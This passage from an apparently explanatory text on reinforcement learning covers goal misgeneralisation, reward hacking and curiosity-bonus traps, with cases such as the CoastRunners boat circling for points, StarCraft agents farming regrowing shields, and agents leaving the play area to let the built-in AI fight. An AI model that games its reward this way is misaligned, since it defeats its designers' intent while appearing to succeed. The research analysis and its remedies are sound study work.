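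Turner claims that a reward doesn't automatically become the agent's goal. Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but he argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. The CoinRun experiments support his claim, because in training the reward always came at the right-hand end of the level.

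The CoinRun experiments don't test Turner's stronger claim, that reinforcement-learning agents won't mainly pursue reward itself. Testing it would require giving the agent a choice between reward without the task and the task without reward, which CoinRun doesn't offer. Turner doesn't rule out reward-seeking agents, and he thinks some people are like this. A sceptical commenter agrees with part of the argument but points out that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, does search for high-reward policies.

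Part of this dispute is about what "goal" means. The post *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* distinguishes the states an agent steers towards from the measure that feedback uses to judge it. After training stops, the agent keeps steering towards those states without the feedback. In CoinRun, the measure of success was reaching the coin, but the agent learned to steer towards the right-hand end of the level.

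On a simpler view, the agent never learned a goal. The network learned to move right because doing so correlated with reward, and it failed when that correlation broke, much as an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them fails when the grass is missing. The permeable wall fits this view well, since a habit of moving right accounts for everything the agent did. Langosco and colleagues seem to have been undecided themselves, since they wrote in one version of their paper that the CoinRun result "suggests" a learned objective of moving right, and in another that it "demonstrates" one.

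They did propose a formal test, which compares two probabilities for a path $\tau$ through the environment. The first, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, is the probability of the path if an agent is pursuing some goal, averaged over possible goals. The second, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is its probability under a fixed rule from observations to actions, averaged over possible rules. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. On a 20 by 20 grid, the test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directedness to paths that led to the goal's old position, and about 7% to paths that wandered at random until they hit a familiar route. But the researchers generated these paths by script and never applied the test to the CoinRun agent. They say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

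The best evidence of something like a goal comes from inside a network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of the maze agents, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in a 5 by 5 area in the top right corner. In about 5,000 new mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner divided, the agent went to the cheese 71.4% of the time. Predictions based on three distances in the maze were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent's choice depended partly on how near the cheese was to the fork, even after allowing for the length of the walk. So this agent had learned both goals rather than replacing one with the other, and which one it followed depended on the layout.

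Mini and colleagues then looked at a layer halfway through the network. It holds 128 small maps of the maze, and 11 of them were active where the cheese was. They replaced the activity in these 11 maps with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese in the other maze was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 values often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze.

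An agent with only a fixed habit of going up and to the right would not respond like this. The network represents a target that an experimenter can move, and the agent finds its way there through mazes it has never seen. But some locations didn't work, and moving the cheese itself had a stronger effect than editing the maps, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. None of this amounts to the inner optimiser that Hubinger and colleagues describe. "Goal" still seems a fair word for what the maze agent has, though a habit explains the CoinRun agent's behaviour about as well as a goal does.

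*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using learned models of the world and of reward. Improving the world model makes the agent more competent, but if the reward model is biased, the same improvement could do harm by making the agent better at reaching the wrong goal.

### Breaking the tie in training

When two goals coincide in every training level, the natural remedy is to include levels where they don't. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels, agents ran past it far less often, and higher shares helped further. These levels don't need to resemble the test levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of each level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. Such small shifts probably work because they affect most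 levels, so an agent that ignores the coin keeps losing reward.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves why rare training levels that separate the true goal from a proxy may not be enough to teach an agent the true goal. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of levels separates the two goals, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere but is otherwise perfect loses at most 1 in each of those levels, and so at most α on average. Real training stops short of the optimum, say within ε of it, so the proxy policy counts as good enough if α is no larger than ε. For example, if 0.1% of levels separate the goals and training gets within 1% of the best return, the agent can still end up pursuing the proxy. The theorem shows that this can happen but doesn't give the probability.

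It did happen in their experiments. They built three maze games similar to those of Langosco and colleagues and varied the share of levels that separate the proxy from the goal from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, agents pursued the proxy until that share reached about 10% in the corner game and in keys and chests, and about 1% in a game where the cheese usually sits on a dish. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every game.

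Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent actually gets. An agent that heads for the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it isn't. Repeatedly selecting high-regret levels will therefore fill the training with levels that expose the proxy. They proved that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable also comes within ε of the best return on any mix of the available levels.

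The practical versions helped, but not always. In the corner game, all of them led agents to the cheese when 1% of levels were separating levels, while ordinary training failed at that share. The most advanced version, which also received the true best return for each level, worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

The best possible return is usually unknown, so the program has to estimate it from the agent's highest score so far in that level. In keys and chests, one version that used this estimate did worse than ordinary training. When there are few chests, agents rarely get a high score by chance, so the estimate stays too low, the regret looks small, and the program passes over levels in which the agent is failing.

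The *CoinRun* replication tried a different method, called ACE. Its agent collected the moved coin in 65.42% of levels, beating the baseline by nearly three times as much as the standard agent did. It also turned back for the coin in the situation where the standard agent stayed stuck at the wall.

Choosing levels by regret also requires a reward function that is correct in the rare levels, so that the agent is rewarded for reaching the cheese wherever it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn that reward functions may be wrong in such rare cases.

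## Loops that the score itself rewards

An agent that has become very good at collecting reward can spend its time going in circles if circling brings the most reward. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. It is the reverse of goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is correct but the agent learns to pursue something else.

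### When circling beats finishing

Suppose an agent in a racing game has two options. It can drive round a loop indefinitely, where each lap takes 10 steps and earns 3 points at the end. Or it can drive to the finish, which takes 50 steps, earns 20 points and ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.99, so a reward $n$ steps away counts for $0.99^n$ of its full value.

Driving round the loop forever is worth

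$$3\gamma^{10} + 3\gamma^{20} + 3\gamma^{30} + \dots = \frac{3\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma^{10}} = \frac{3 \times 0.9044}{0.0956} \approx 28.4$$

Finishing is worth 20 × 0.605 = 12.1. The reward for finishing would have to exceed 28.4 / 0.605, or about 47, to beat the loop.

The agent could also do one lap and then finish. That is worth 0.904 × (3 + 12.1) = 13.7, which is more than finishing at once. But after the lap the agent is back where it started and the same is true again, so it keeps doing laps and never finishes.

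A different discount factor wouldn't help:

| Discount factor | Loop forever | Finish now | Prize needed to beat the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 312 |
| 0.978 | 12.0 | 6.6 | 37 |
| 0.99 | 28.4 | 12.1 | 47 |
| 0.999 | 298 | 19.0 | 314 |

A prize 50 steps away is worth almost nothing with a low discount factor, while with a high one the endless laps add up to far more than the prize. The prize needed to outweigh the laps is smallest at a discount factor of about 0.978, and even there 20 points is too little.

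Changing the reward helps. If the loop gave its reward only once, the agent would do one lap and then finish. A penalty of more than about 0.27 points per step would also make finishing the better choice, because an agent that circles forever keeps incurring it. A time limit helps less. With 1,000 steps and no discounting, the best plan is to do 95 laps and then finish, and the agent can follow it only if its observations include the time left.

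The circling agent is succeeding by the score it is given. Its estimate of the reward is already correct, as it was with the rattling door, so a better learning method would only lead the agent to the loop sooner.

### A boat race

The best-known real case comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points only for hitting targets beside the route, not for moving along the course. Most people, however, think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes what happened when researchers trained an agent on the game's score.

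In a boat-racing game described by OpenAI, an agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it arrived just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and drove the wrong way, but its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players. OpenAI reports that no one could score as much by completing the course normally, so the circling can't be explained by a failure to learn to race.

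The researchers had put the game into an internal benchmark for racing because they assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. The assumption was understandable, since targets along a route draw a player forward if each one can be hit only once. Dharna and colleagues point out that a slightly different layout, or a course without a lagoon, would probably not have produced the circling. The scoring rules alone weren't enough to predict the loop, because it also depended on how quickly the targets came back and how close together they were.

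### Shields that grow back

Researchers wrote the reward for the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge themselves, whereas the CoastRunners score came with the game. The challenge is a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, and the team fights units run by the game's built-in program.

An untrained team rarely wins a battle, so the designers added a reward for damage. According to *SMAClite* (2023), all agents receive a shared reward at each step, equal to the health and shield points they have just removed from the enemy. The challenge divides this by the enemy's total health and shields plus any bonuses, then multiplies by 20, so the rewards for a whole battle should total between 0 and 20.

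Units of the Protoss race regrow their shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the challenge's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to exploit this. Instead of destroying Protoss units when they had the chance, the agents repeatedly let the shields recover and shot them down again.

Without bonuses, killing a hypothetical enemy with 100 health points and 50 shield points earns a reward of 20. Shooting down only its shield earns 6.7, so doing that four times earns 26.7 and leaves the enemy alive.

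A return above 20 could have served as a warning here, because the designers intended 20 to be the maximum. But regeneration during a normal fight can also push the total over 20, so a higher return doesn't prove farming. CoastRunners had no such maximum to check against.

Removing the extra reward didn't make the agents fight properly either. Jakob Foerster, who also worked on the challenge, described experiments without reward shaping in which the reward rose during training as hoped. But the agents had learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units. StarCraft's built-in program then took over the units and fought the battle fairly competently. The designers stopped this by changing how the environment handled its boundary.

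### Staying on the first level

NetHack is a text-based dungeon game in which the player has to descend through around 50 levels, fetch an amulet and escape with it. A winning game takes hundreds of thousands of steps, and a player who dies starts again in a new dungeon. An agent rewarded only for winning would have nothing to learn from, so researchers usually train on the in-game score, which includes points for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper.

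*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports on a competition that ranked entries by number of ascensions, then by median score. No entry came close to ascending, so the median score decided the ranking. Several teams kept their agents on the top levels of the dungeon, where weak characters were safer. But agents that don't explore run out of food, and many fainted from hunger and died.

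Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents learned to camp on early levels and kill monsters there, but some of these agents probably didn't learn to do so. Hambro and colleagues describe the restriction to early levels as intentional, and the three best entries overall were hand-written programs with no learning. The best entry in the neural-network category, which also shows signs of staying on the first level, had learned only how to fight, and its rules for exploring the dungeon were hand-written. So the scoring influenced the programmers as well as the learning algorithms.

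Unlike CoastRunners, NetHack also gives far more points for reaching the real goal than for camping, but the agents had practically no chance of reaching it. Human games that end in ascension average 6.98 million points, while the winning entry had a median score of 5,300. Ranking entries by their median score further weakened the incentive to pursue ascension. Under a ranking by mean score, one average ascension in about 1,300 games would count as much as scoring 5,300 every time. Such rare successes have almost no effect on a median, and teams did better by raising the scores of their weakest characters. Hambro and colleagues suggest that future contests should instead reward specific achievements on the way to ascension.

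### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward on the half of each lap that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the other half. Circles of a certain size are also very stable on a bicycle, which probably contributed to the behaviour. This case led fairly directly to a theory of which extra rewards are safe.

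*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduces the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the last one. Each step between positions gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. To speed up learning, somebody adds 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip gains 1. After 100 round trips, the agent has collected as much reward as the goal gives, and it can continue indefinitely.

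The remedy is to charge for the step back as much as the step forward paid. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to the next state $s'$ is then

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

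In the row of four positions, let the potentials be 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns an extra 3, but a step back now loses 3. A round trip scores −2 in total, the same as it would without the added rewards.

The same cancellation occurs on any path. Over $n$ steps from $s_0$ to $s_n$, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}\big[\gamma\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_{n-1})\big]$$

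Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. Only the two ends remain:

$$\gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the path is a cycle, $s_n$ is the same state as $s_0$, and the total is $(\gamma^n - 1)\,\Phi(s_0)$. Without discounting, this is zero, so the extra reward gives the agent no reason to repeat the cycle.

With discounting, the total isn't quite zero. For a 10-step loop that starts at a potential of 10, with γ at 0.99, each lap loses about 0.96. If the potential were −10, each lap would gain 0.96, but after discounting, the gains from looping forever would add up to 10, the same as an agent gets by going straight to a finish with a potential of 0. In general, every complete path from $s_0$ brings the same total extra reward, $-\Phi(s_0)$.

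This kind of shaping shifts every policy's return from a given state by the same amount, so the policies keep their order and the best one stays best. Klassen notes that nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. Each such extra reward would cause trouble in some environments, but not necessarily in all. The Pokémon agent's reward for new locations was of this kind and worked well, whereas its healing reward added points for regained health without subtracting any for lost health, and kept some agents in a cave. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by describing all the reward changes that leave the optimal policies unchanged.

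### Choosing a potential

The ideal potential is the best achievable return from each state. With it, the agent would need to look only one step ahead, but a designer who knew those values wouldn't need to train an agent. In practice, designers have to use a rough estimate.

Klassen describes a test problem on a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction at least 80% of the time. The agent makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress per step, so the shaping potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. With shaping, moving one square closer to the goal gives a reward of −1 + 1.25 = 0.25, and moving one square away gives −1 − 1.25 = −2.25. Without shaping, both moves give −1, and the agent has to reach the goal before it can learn the difference.

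A potential can also include intermediate goals. In another version of the grid, the agent has to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rises with each flag. This works because the state includes the flags collected so far. Collecting the same flag twice doesn't raise the count, so the agent can't earn extra reward by repeating it.

For Q-learning with a table, this kind of shaping has the same effect as adding each state's potential to the starting estimates for its actions. The potential is therefore a first guess that the agent gradually corrects from experience, and the quality of that guess determines whether shaping saves or wastes training time. For example, if the potential rises as the straight-line distance to a goal behind a wall shrinks, the agent will be drawn to the wall and have to learn its way out. The theorem guarantees that the best policy is still the best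 one, but not that the agent will find it in the training time available.

### A score that is itself wrong

The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy of the designer's original reward, even if that reward is a bad one. In the invented racing game, suppose the official score is 3 points per lap and 20 for finishing, and the designer adds shaping with a potential of 10 at the start. The loop is now worth 18.4 and finishing is worth 2.1. Both values have dropped by 10, so the loop is still worth 16.3 more than finishing.

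If the 3 points per lap were only an extra reward meant to help the agent reach the finish, the designer could replace them with a potential. The loop would then have no advantage, and the agent would drive to the finish for its 20 points. The designer therefore has to decide which rewards express the objective and which only help with learning, because this can't be determined mathematically.

The two are easy to confuse in CoastRunners. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that made going in circles the optimal policy, which is fair if the underlying reward is for finishing the race. But the agent trained on the game's score, which by OpenAI's account didn't directly reward progress round the course. Adding potential-based shaping to that score would have left circling optimal. A designer would first have to write a new reward for finishing, and could then use progress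 along the course as the potential.

The StarCraft damage reward is easier to repair, because winning the battle was always the aim. The potential can be defined as minus the enemy's remaining health and shields. Damage then raises it and regrowth lowers it by the same amount, so the agent gains nothing by repeatedly damaging a shield and letting it regrow.

However, the potential has to be 0 once the battle is over, even after a defeat. Suppose the enemy starts with 150 points and the agents lose after removing 60. They receive 60 for the damage and another 90 at the final step, when the potential jumps from −90 to 0. Their total is 150, the same as a winning team's. The theorem requires this final reward even when the agents lose. The shaping helps the agents learn which shots do damage, but any preference for winning has to come from a separate reward for winning.

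A designer therefore can't use a potential to make agents do as much damage as possible even in defeat. This may be partly why many engineers don't use the method. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, several studies found that it speeds up learning, but mostly in grid worlds and other small systems, while most successful work in robotics has used simpler extra rewards without the guarantee. Engineers who use those simpler rewards have to check for profitable loops by watching the agent.

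The original theorem also requires the potential to depend only on the state. A curiosity bonus usually depends on what the agent has seen before, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Researchers have since developed corrected forms for such bonuses.

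## Curiosity rewards and the traps they create

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player searches an underground temple for keys and treasure. Even with perfect play, the rewards are hundreds of steps apart. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent pressing buttons at random finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million. Until it finds the key, every reward is 0. If the agent's estimates also start at 0, every prediction error is 0 and the agent learns nothing.

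A curiosity reward, or exploration bonus, gives the agent something to learn from in the meantime. At each step the agent receives

$$r_t = e_t + \beta\, i_t$$

where $e_t$ is the task's own reward, $i_t$ is the bonus and β (beta) is a weight the designer chooses. The bonus should be high in unfamiliar situations and fade as they become familiar, so that the task's reward eventually decides what the agent does. Most of the traps come from bonuses that don't fade when they should, or that fade too early.

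### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on $n(s)$, the number of times the agent has visited a state:

$$i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

The first visit to a state earns a bonus of 1, the hundredth 0.1 and the ten-thousandth 0.01. This works in a small maze, but a video game rarely shows exactly the same screen twice, so nearly every screen would have a visit count of 1.

Marc Bellemare and colleagues got round this in 2016 with a pseudo-count. They trained a model to assign a probability to each screen, then measured how much that probability rose when the model saw the screen once more. If it is ρ before and ρ′ after, the pseudo-count is

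$$\hat{n} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

For example, if seeing a screen once more raises the probability the model assigns to it from 2% to 3%, the pseudo-count is about 2 and the bonus is about 0.7. If the probability rises only to 2.01%, the model must already have seen many similar screens, so the pseudo-count is about 196 and the bonus is about 0.07.

Burda and colleagues report that an agent with this bonus explored 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge and scored up to 6,600 points. Agents without a special exploration method can reliably get about 2,500.

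### Rewarding surprise

Another approach is to train a network to predict the next observation from the current one and the agent's action, and use the prediction error as the bonus. The error tends to be large in situations the agent has rarely met, and it shrinks with experience.

Deepak Pathak and colleagues developed an influential version in 2017, the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM). It predicts a compressed description φ of the next observation instead of its pixels, and apart from a constant factor the bonus is

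$$i_t = \big\|\hat{\varphi}(s_{t+1}) - \varphi(s_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

A second network learns to infer the agent's action from two successive observations, and this training shapes φ. Leaves blowing in the wind don't help with that task, so φ tends to omit them.

Random network distillation (RND), the method of Burda and colleagues, doesn't predict the future at all. It uses two networks. The target network $f$ has random weights that never change, and turns each screen into a list of arbitrary numbers. The predictor network $\hat{f}$ trains on the screens the agent has seen, learning to reproduce those numbers. The bonus is its error on the new screen:

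$$i_t = \big\|\hat{f}(s_{t+1}) - f(s_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

If the predictor learned to copy the target perfectly on every possible screen, the bonus would vanish everywhere. Burda and colleagues tested for this by training predictors on images of handwritten digits, mixing zeros with one other digit. The error on new images of the other digit fell as that digit's share of the training images grew, so the error did depend on how familiar a kind of image was.

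They also had to decide whether a curious agent should count bonuses it could earn after a "game over". Ignoring those bonuses makes a risky jump towards an unseen room look worse than it is, because the agent could carry on exploring in the next game. They therefore counted bonuses across games. Doing the same with the game's points would create a loop in which the agent collects a reward near the start, dies on purpose and repeats. Their agent adds two value estimates, one for points that stops at a game over and one for bonuses that continues into later games.

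The table shows average final scores on six Atari games with sparse rewards. All three agents use PPO, and "next-screen error" is a bonus for failing to predict the random features of the next screen.

| Game | RND | No bonus | Next-screen error | Best earlier result | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 2,209 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 3,700 | 4,753 |
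| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 15,806 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,380 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,813 | 1,188 |

RND made a large difference in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture, and almost none in the other three. In Venture, either bonus raised the score from 0 to above human level. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained on the RND bonus alone, without the game's points, still found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms, and one run found 21.

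### Noise that never becomes familiar

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the next-screen bonus scored far lower than the agent with no bonus. Researchers call the cause the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing static and never leaves it.

Suppose a display shows a random digit from 0 to 9 at every step. The best possible forecast gives each digit a probability of 0.1. Whichever digit appears, that forecast is off by 0.9 for the right digit and by 0.1 for each of the other nine, so the squared error is

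$$0.9^2 + 9 \times 0.1^2 = 0.9$$

More training can't reduce this error. If the scene followed a rule, the error would fall to 0 once the network learned it.

The essay *Goal Hijacking* calculates when such a stream of bonuses outweighs the reward for the task. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching the display forever is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.99) = 90 times β. A goal worth 10 points that lies 50 familiar steps away is worth 6.05 now. Any β above about 0.07 therefore makes the display the better choice. A smaller β avoids the trap but also weakens the bonus in places the agent needs to explore.

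The essay recommends bonuses that run out, such as those based on visit counts, and claims that their total is finite. That isn't true of a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$th visit, whose total keeps growing, from about 19 after 100 visits to 199 after 10,000. But each further visit adds less, so the value of staying falls towards 0. Counting visits would soon make the bonus for watching a single random digit small. It wouldn't help with a screen of ten random digits, because there are ten billion possible screens and almost every one the agent saw would be new.

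A person's curiosity about a particular question ends when they find the answer. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) lists this among the properties that machine curiosity mostly lacks. When a question has no answer, a reward for prediction error can continue indefinitely.

Montezuma's Revenge contains no television, but Burda and colleagues had added randomness by making the game sometimes repeat the agent's previous action, as in some of the Atari tests described earlier. They found that the agent with the next-screen bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it couldn't know whether one more step would take it into the next room. If the game replaced a quarter of its actions, the best forecast of which room comes next would keep a squared error of 0.375 for as long as the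 agent stayed there. Randomness can free an agent from an exact loop, as in the earlier grid example, but here it caused the loop. Similar behaviour appeared in Private Eye and Pitfall!.

RND is much less vulnerable to this. Its predictor only has to produce an output for the screen that appeared, and the correct output for a given screen never changes. Both rooms soon become familiar, even though the agent can't predict which one comes next. A screen of constantly changing static would probably still attract the agent for a while, because each new image earns a reward until the predictor learns to handle static in general.

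### The Pokémon agent and the flowers

Peter Whidden's Pokémon Red agent stayed in the starting town among animated flowers and water. Its bonus was closer to counting than to prediction. Whidden presented the project in the video *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and later described the reward more fully to Dharna and colleagues.

The system shrank each screen and searched its stored screens for close matches. It gave a reward and stored the new screen only if it found no match within a set distance.

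People also walked about in the spot where the agent settled. The flowers, water and people are each simple, but together they produce many different pictures. For example, five people who can each stand in any of ten places give 100,000 arrangements.

Whidden fixed the problem by raising how much a screen had to differ from earlier ones to count as new. Suppose the animations alter 3% of a screen and walking into a new street alters 40%. The agent would earn rewards for both with a threshold of 2%, but only for the street with a threshold of 10%. After the fix, the agent stopped earning rewards from the flowers and began to explore the rest of the map.

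The fix depends on unimportant changes being smaller than important ones. That is roughly true of scenery in Pokémon Red, but an opening door or a new line of dialogue may alter fewer pixels than a stretch of water. Dharna and colleagues discuss instead giving the agent a more abstract description of the screen, which would record that flowers are present but not their exact shape. They suspect the agent might then find new ways to produce novelty in the abstract description. They also point out that Whidden could see what was holding the agent's attention, and that this will be harder in more complex problems.

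Even without the flowers, the bonus was a poor guide to the game. GamesRadar reports that new screens came mostly from moving forward, so the agent ran away from every battle until Whidden added a reward for its creatures' levels. It eventually beat the first gym but still hadn't found the second after 50,000 hours of play.

The second version of Whidden's program, described on Whidden's project page, *Train RL agents to play Pokemon Red*, replaces the screen comparison with a reward for reaching new map coordinates. Animations can't create new coordinates, so they no longer earn rewards. This version gets as far as Cerulean City, where the second gym is, but it also has other changes, so the new reward may not fully explain its progress. A programmer can only use this reward if the game's memory, or some other instrument, shows where the agent is.

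### Skulls, keys and abandoned corridors

Once an RND agent has collected all the points it can reliably get, it often keeps interacting with dangerous objects, a habit Burda and colleagues call "dancing with skulls". In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumps back and forth over a rolling skull, slips between laser gates and steps on and off disappearing bridges.

Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. With a count bonus, a safe square the agent has visited 10,000 times would give 0.01, while a laser gate it has passed 100 times would give 0.1. When no more points are within reach, even a small difference in the bonus can determine what the agent does. The agent also counts bonuses it would get after dying, which may add to the effect.

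An agent can get used to the skull, but not to the television. Each jump makes the next slightly less rewarding, so this trap should weaken with enough training, though new dangers can replace old ones.

The bonus can also encourage the agent to spend something it will need later. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but only once, and the last room lies behind two doors. To finish, the agent has to save two keys and pass by doors it could open for an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving keys was too small to make this worthwhile, and their agent rarely did it. Once the agent has used too many keys, it can't finish the level, but the points it has just earned and the new rooms it has reached make the mistake look like progress. One run in their longest experiment did visit all 24 rooms and complete the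 level once.

Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues, who developed a method called Go-Explore, use the term "detachment" for a trap that arises when a bonus runs out too soon. Suppose the starting room has a corridor on each side. An agent has gone ten squares into the left one on 100 trips, so each of those squares now gives a bonus of 0.1. The eleventh square would give a bonus of 1, but the agent has never reached it, so its estimate of the reward for going left doesn't include that bonus.

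The agent then happens to enter the right-hand corridor, where every square is new. It stays there until the bonuses for those squares are used up too. By then the bonuses don't particularly favour going back to the left, although the unexplored part is only one step beyond where the agent stopped. If the agent uses a neural network, it may also have lost the ability to get there, because all its recent training was on the other corridor.

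Dyna-Q+ was less exposed to this in the changing mazes because its bonus grew again while the agent was away. Go-Explore keeps an archive of places it has reached and returns to a promising one before exploring, so the bonus no longer has to lead the agent back.

### Rewarding learning instead of surprise

If noise is the problem, an obvious solution is to reward the fall in prediction error instead of the error itself:

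$$i_t = E_{\text{before}} - E_{\text{after}}$$

Researchers use the term learning progress for a reward based on how much the agent's error falls. The random digit has an error of 0.9 both before and after training, so it gives no reward. A learnable scene whose error falls from 0.9 to 0 gives a total reward of 0.9, however long the learning takes, and then no more. *Subjective functions* (2025) credits Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues (2007) with the insight that improvement is a better reward than the current level of error, because rewarding current error gets agents stuck in unpredictable places.

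In practice, the change in error is hard to measure. Suppose a network guesses the random digit as a single number. Its best guess is always 4.5, and the squared error ranges from 0.25 to 20.25. If the agent averages 100 observations before training and 100 after, the two averages will typically differ by about 1 by chance, which the agent could mistake for progress. Burda and colleagues also rejected such methods because they required too much computation at the scale they needed.

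*Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a network's error can stay level or even rise for a time while the network is still learning. A reward for falling error would then be zero or negative just when the agent should persist. The paper proposes measuring changes in the network's weights instead. It contrasts this with Learning Progress Monitoring (Hou et al., 2026), which trains a second model to track how the error develops. That gives a better estimate of the change in error, but it doesn't help if this change is the wrong thing to measure.

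*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) describes C-TeC, which uses a different kind of bonus, derived from learning how observations relate to each other in time. The agent covered every reachable part of a 256 by 256 grid despite noise from a region of random colours. This is encouraging, but covering a grid is much simpler than finishing a game.

In the most thorough theoretical treatment, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) ask what an agent would do if it maximised each kind of bonus perfectly. This assumption rules out poor training as the cause of any bad behaviour.

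Their main example is a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. In inspection mode, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display stays dark. In play mode, it doesn't learn this, but the display keeps producing digits and colours by a random rule that the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in either mode.

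One of the rewards Viteri and colleagues examine is surprise, measured as −log₂ of the probability the agent had given to what it observed. The first observation gives 2 bits on average in both modes. After that, each look at the display gives 1 bit in play mode and 0 in inspection mode. They prove that the best policies for this reward always skip the inspection, for every discount factor between 0 and 1. A count bonus leads to the same choice if the agent adds up its rewards over at least 64 steps.

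A reward for information about the machine itself favours inspection at every such discount factor, because the agent has nothing left to learn about the display. Without discounting, this preference disappears, because an agent that skips the inspection but listens forever gains the same information on average, and the total reward no longer depends on how long that takes.

The agent's choice can also depend on how the reward measures a change in belief. In another example, the agent can learn four unknown bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. There are 16 possibilities, and the agent starts by giving each a probability of 1/16. Suppose the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in these probabilities. Learning all four bits at once raises one probability by 15/16 and lowers the other fifteen by 1/16 each, for a total of 1.875. Learning a single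 bit rules out half of the remaining possibilities and doubles the probability of the rest, for a total change of 1. Three such steps give 3, so the agent gets more reward for learning three bits than for learning all four. If the reward is the information gained instead, the first option gives 4 bits and the second gives 3, so the agent correctly chooses to learn all four.

Viteri and colleagues show that undiscounted information gain always rewards better exploration if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent initially gives each a probability above 0. An agent can keep a probability for every possible world in a toy problem, but an agent that plays Atari games from the screen doesn't do this.

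### Cancelling or limiting the bonus

The other approach is to keep an imperfect bonus but stop it from changing which policy is best. In 2024, Grant Forbes and colleagues extended potential-based shaping to curiosity bonuses with generalised reward matching (GRM), which pairs each bonus with a later deduction that cancels it.

In a simple version, an agent that receives a bonus $i$ now loses $i/\gamma^D$ after $D$ more steps. The later loss is larger to make up for discounting, so the two add up to zero:

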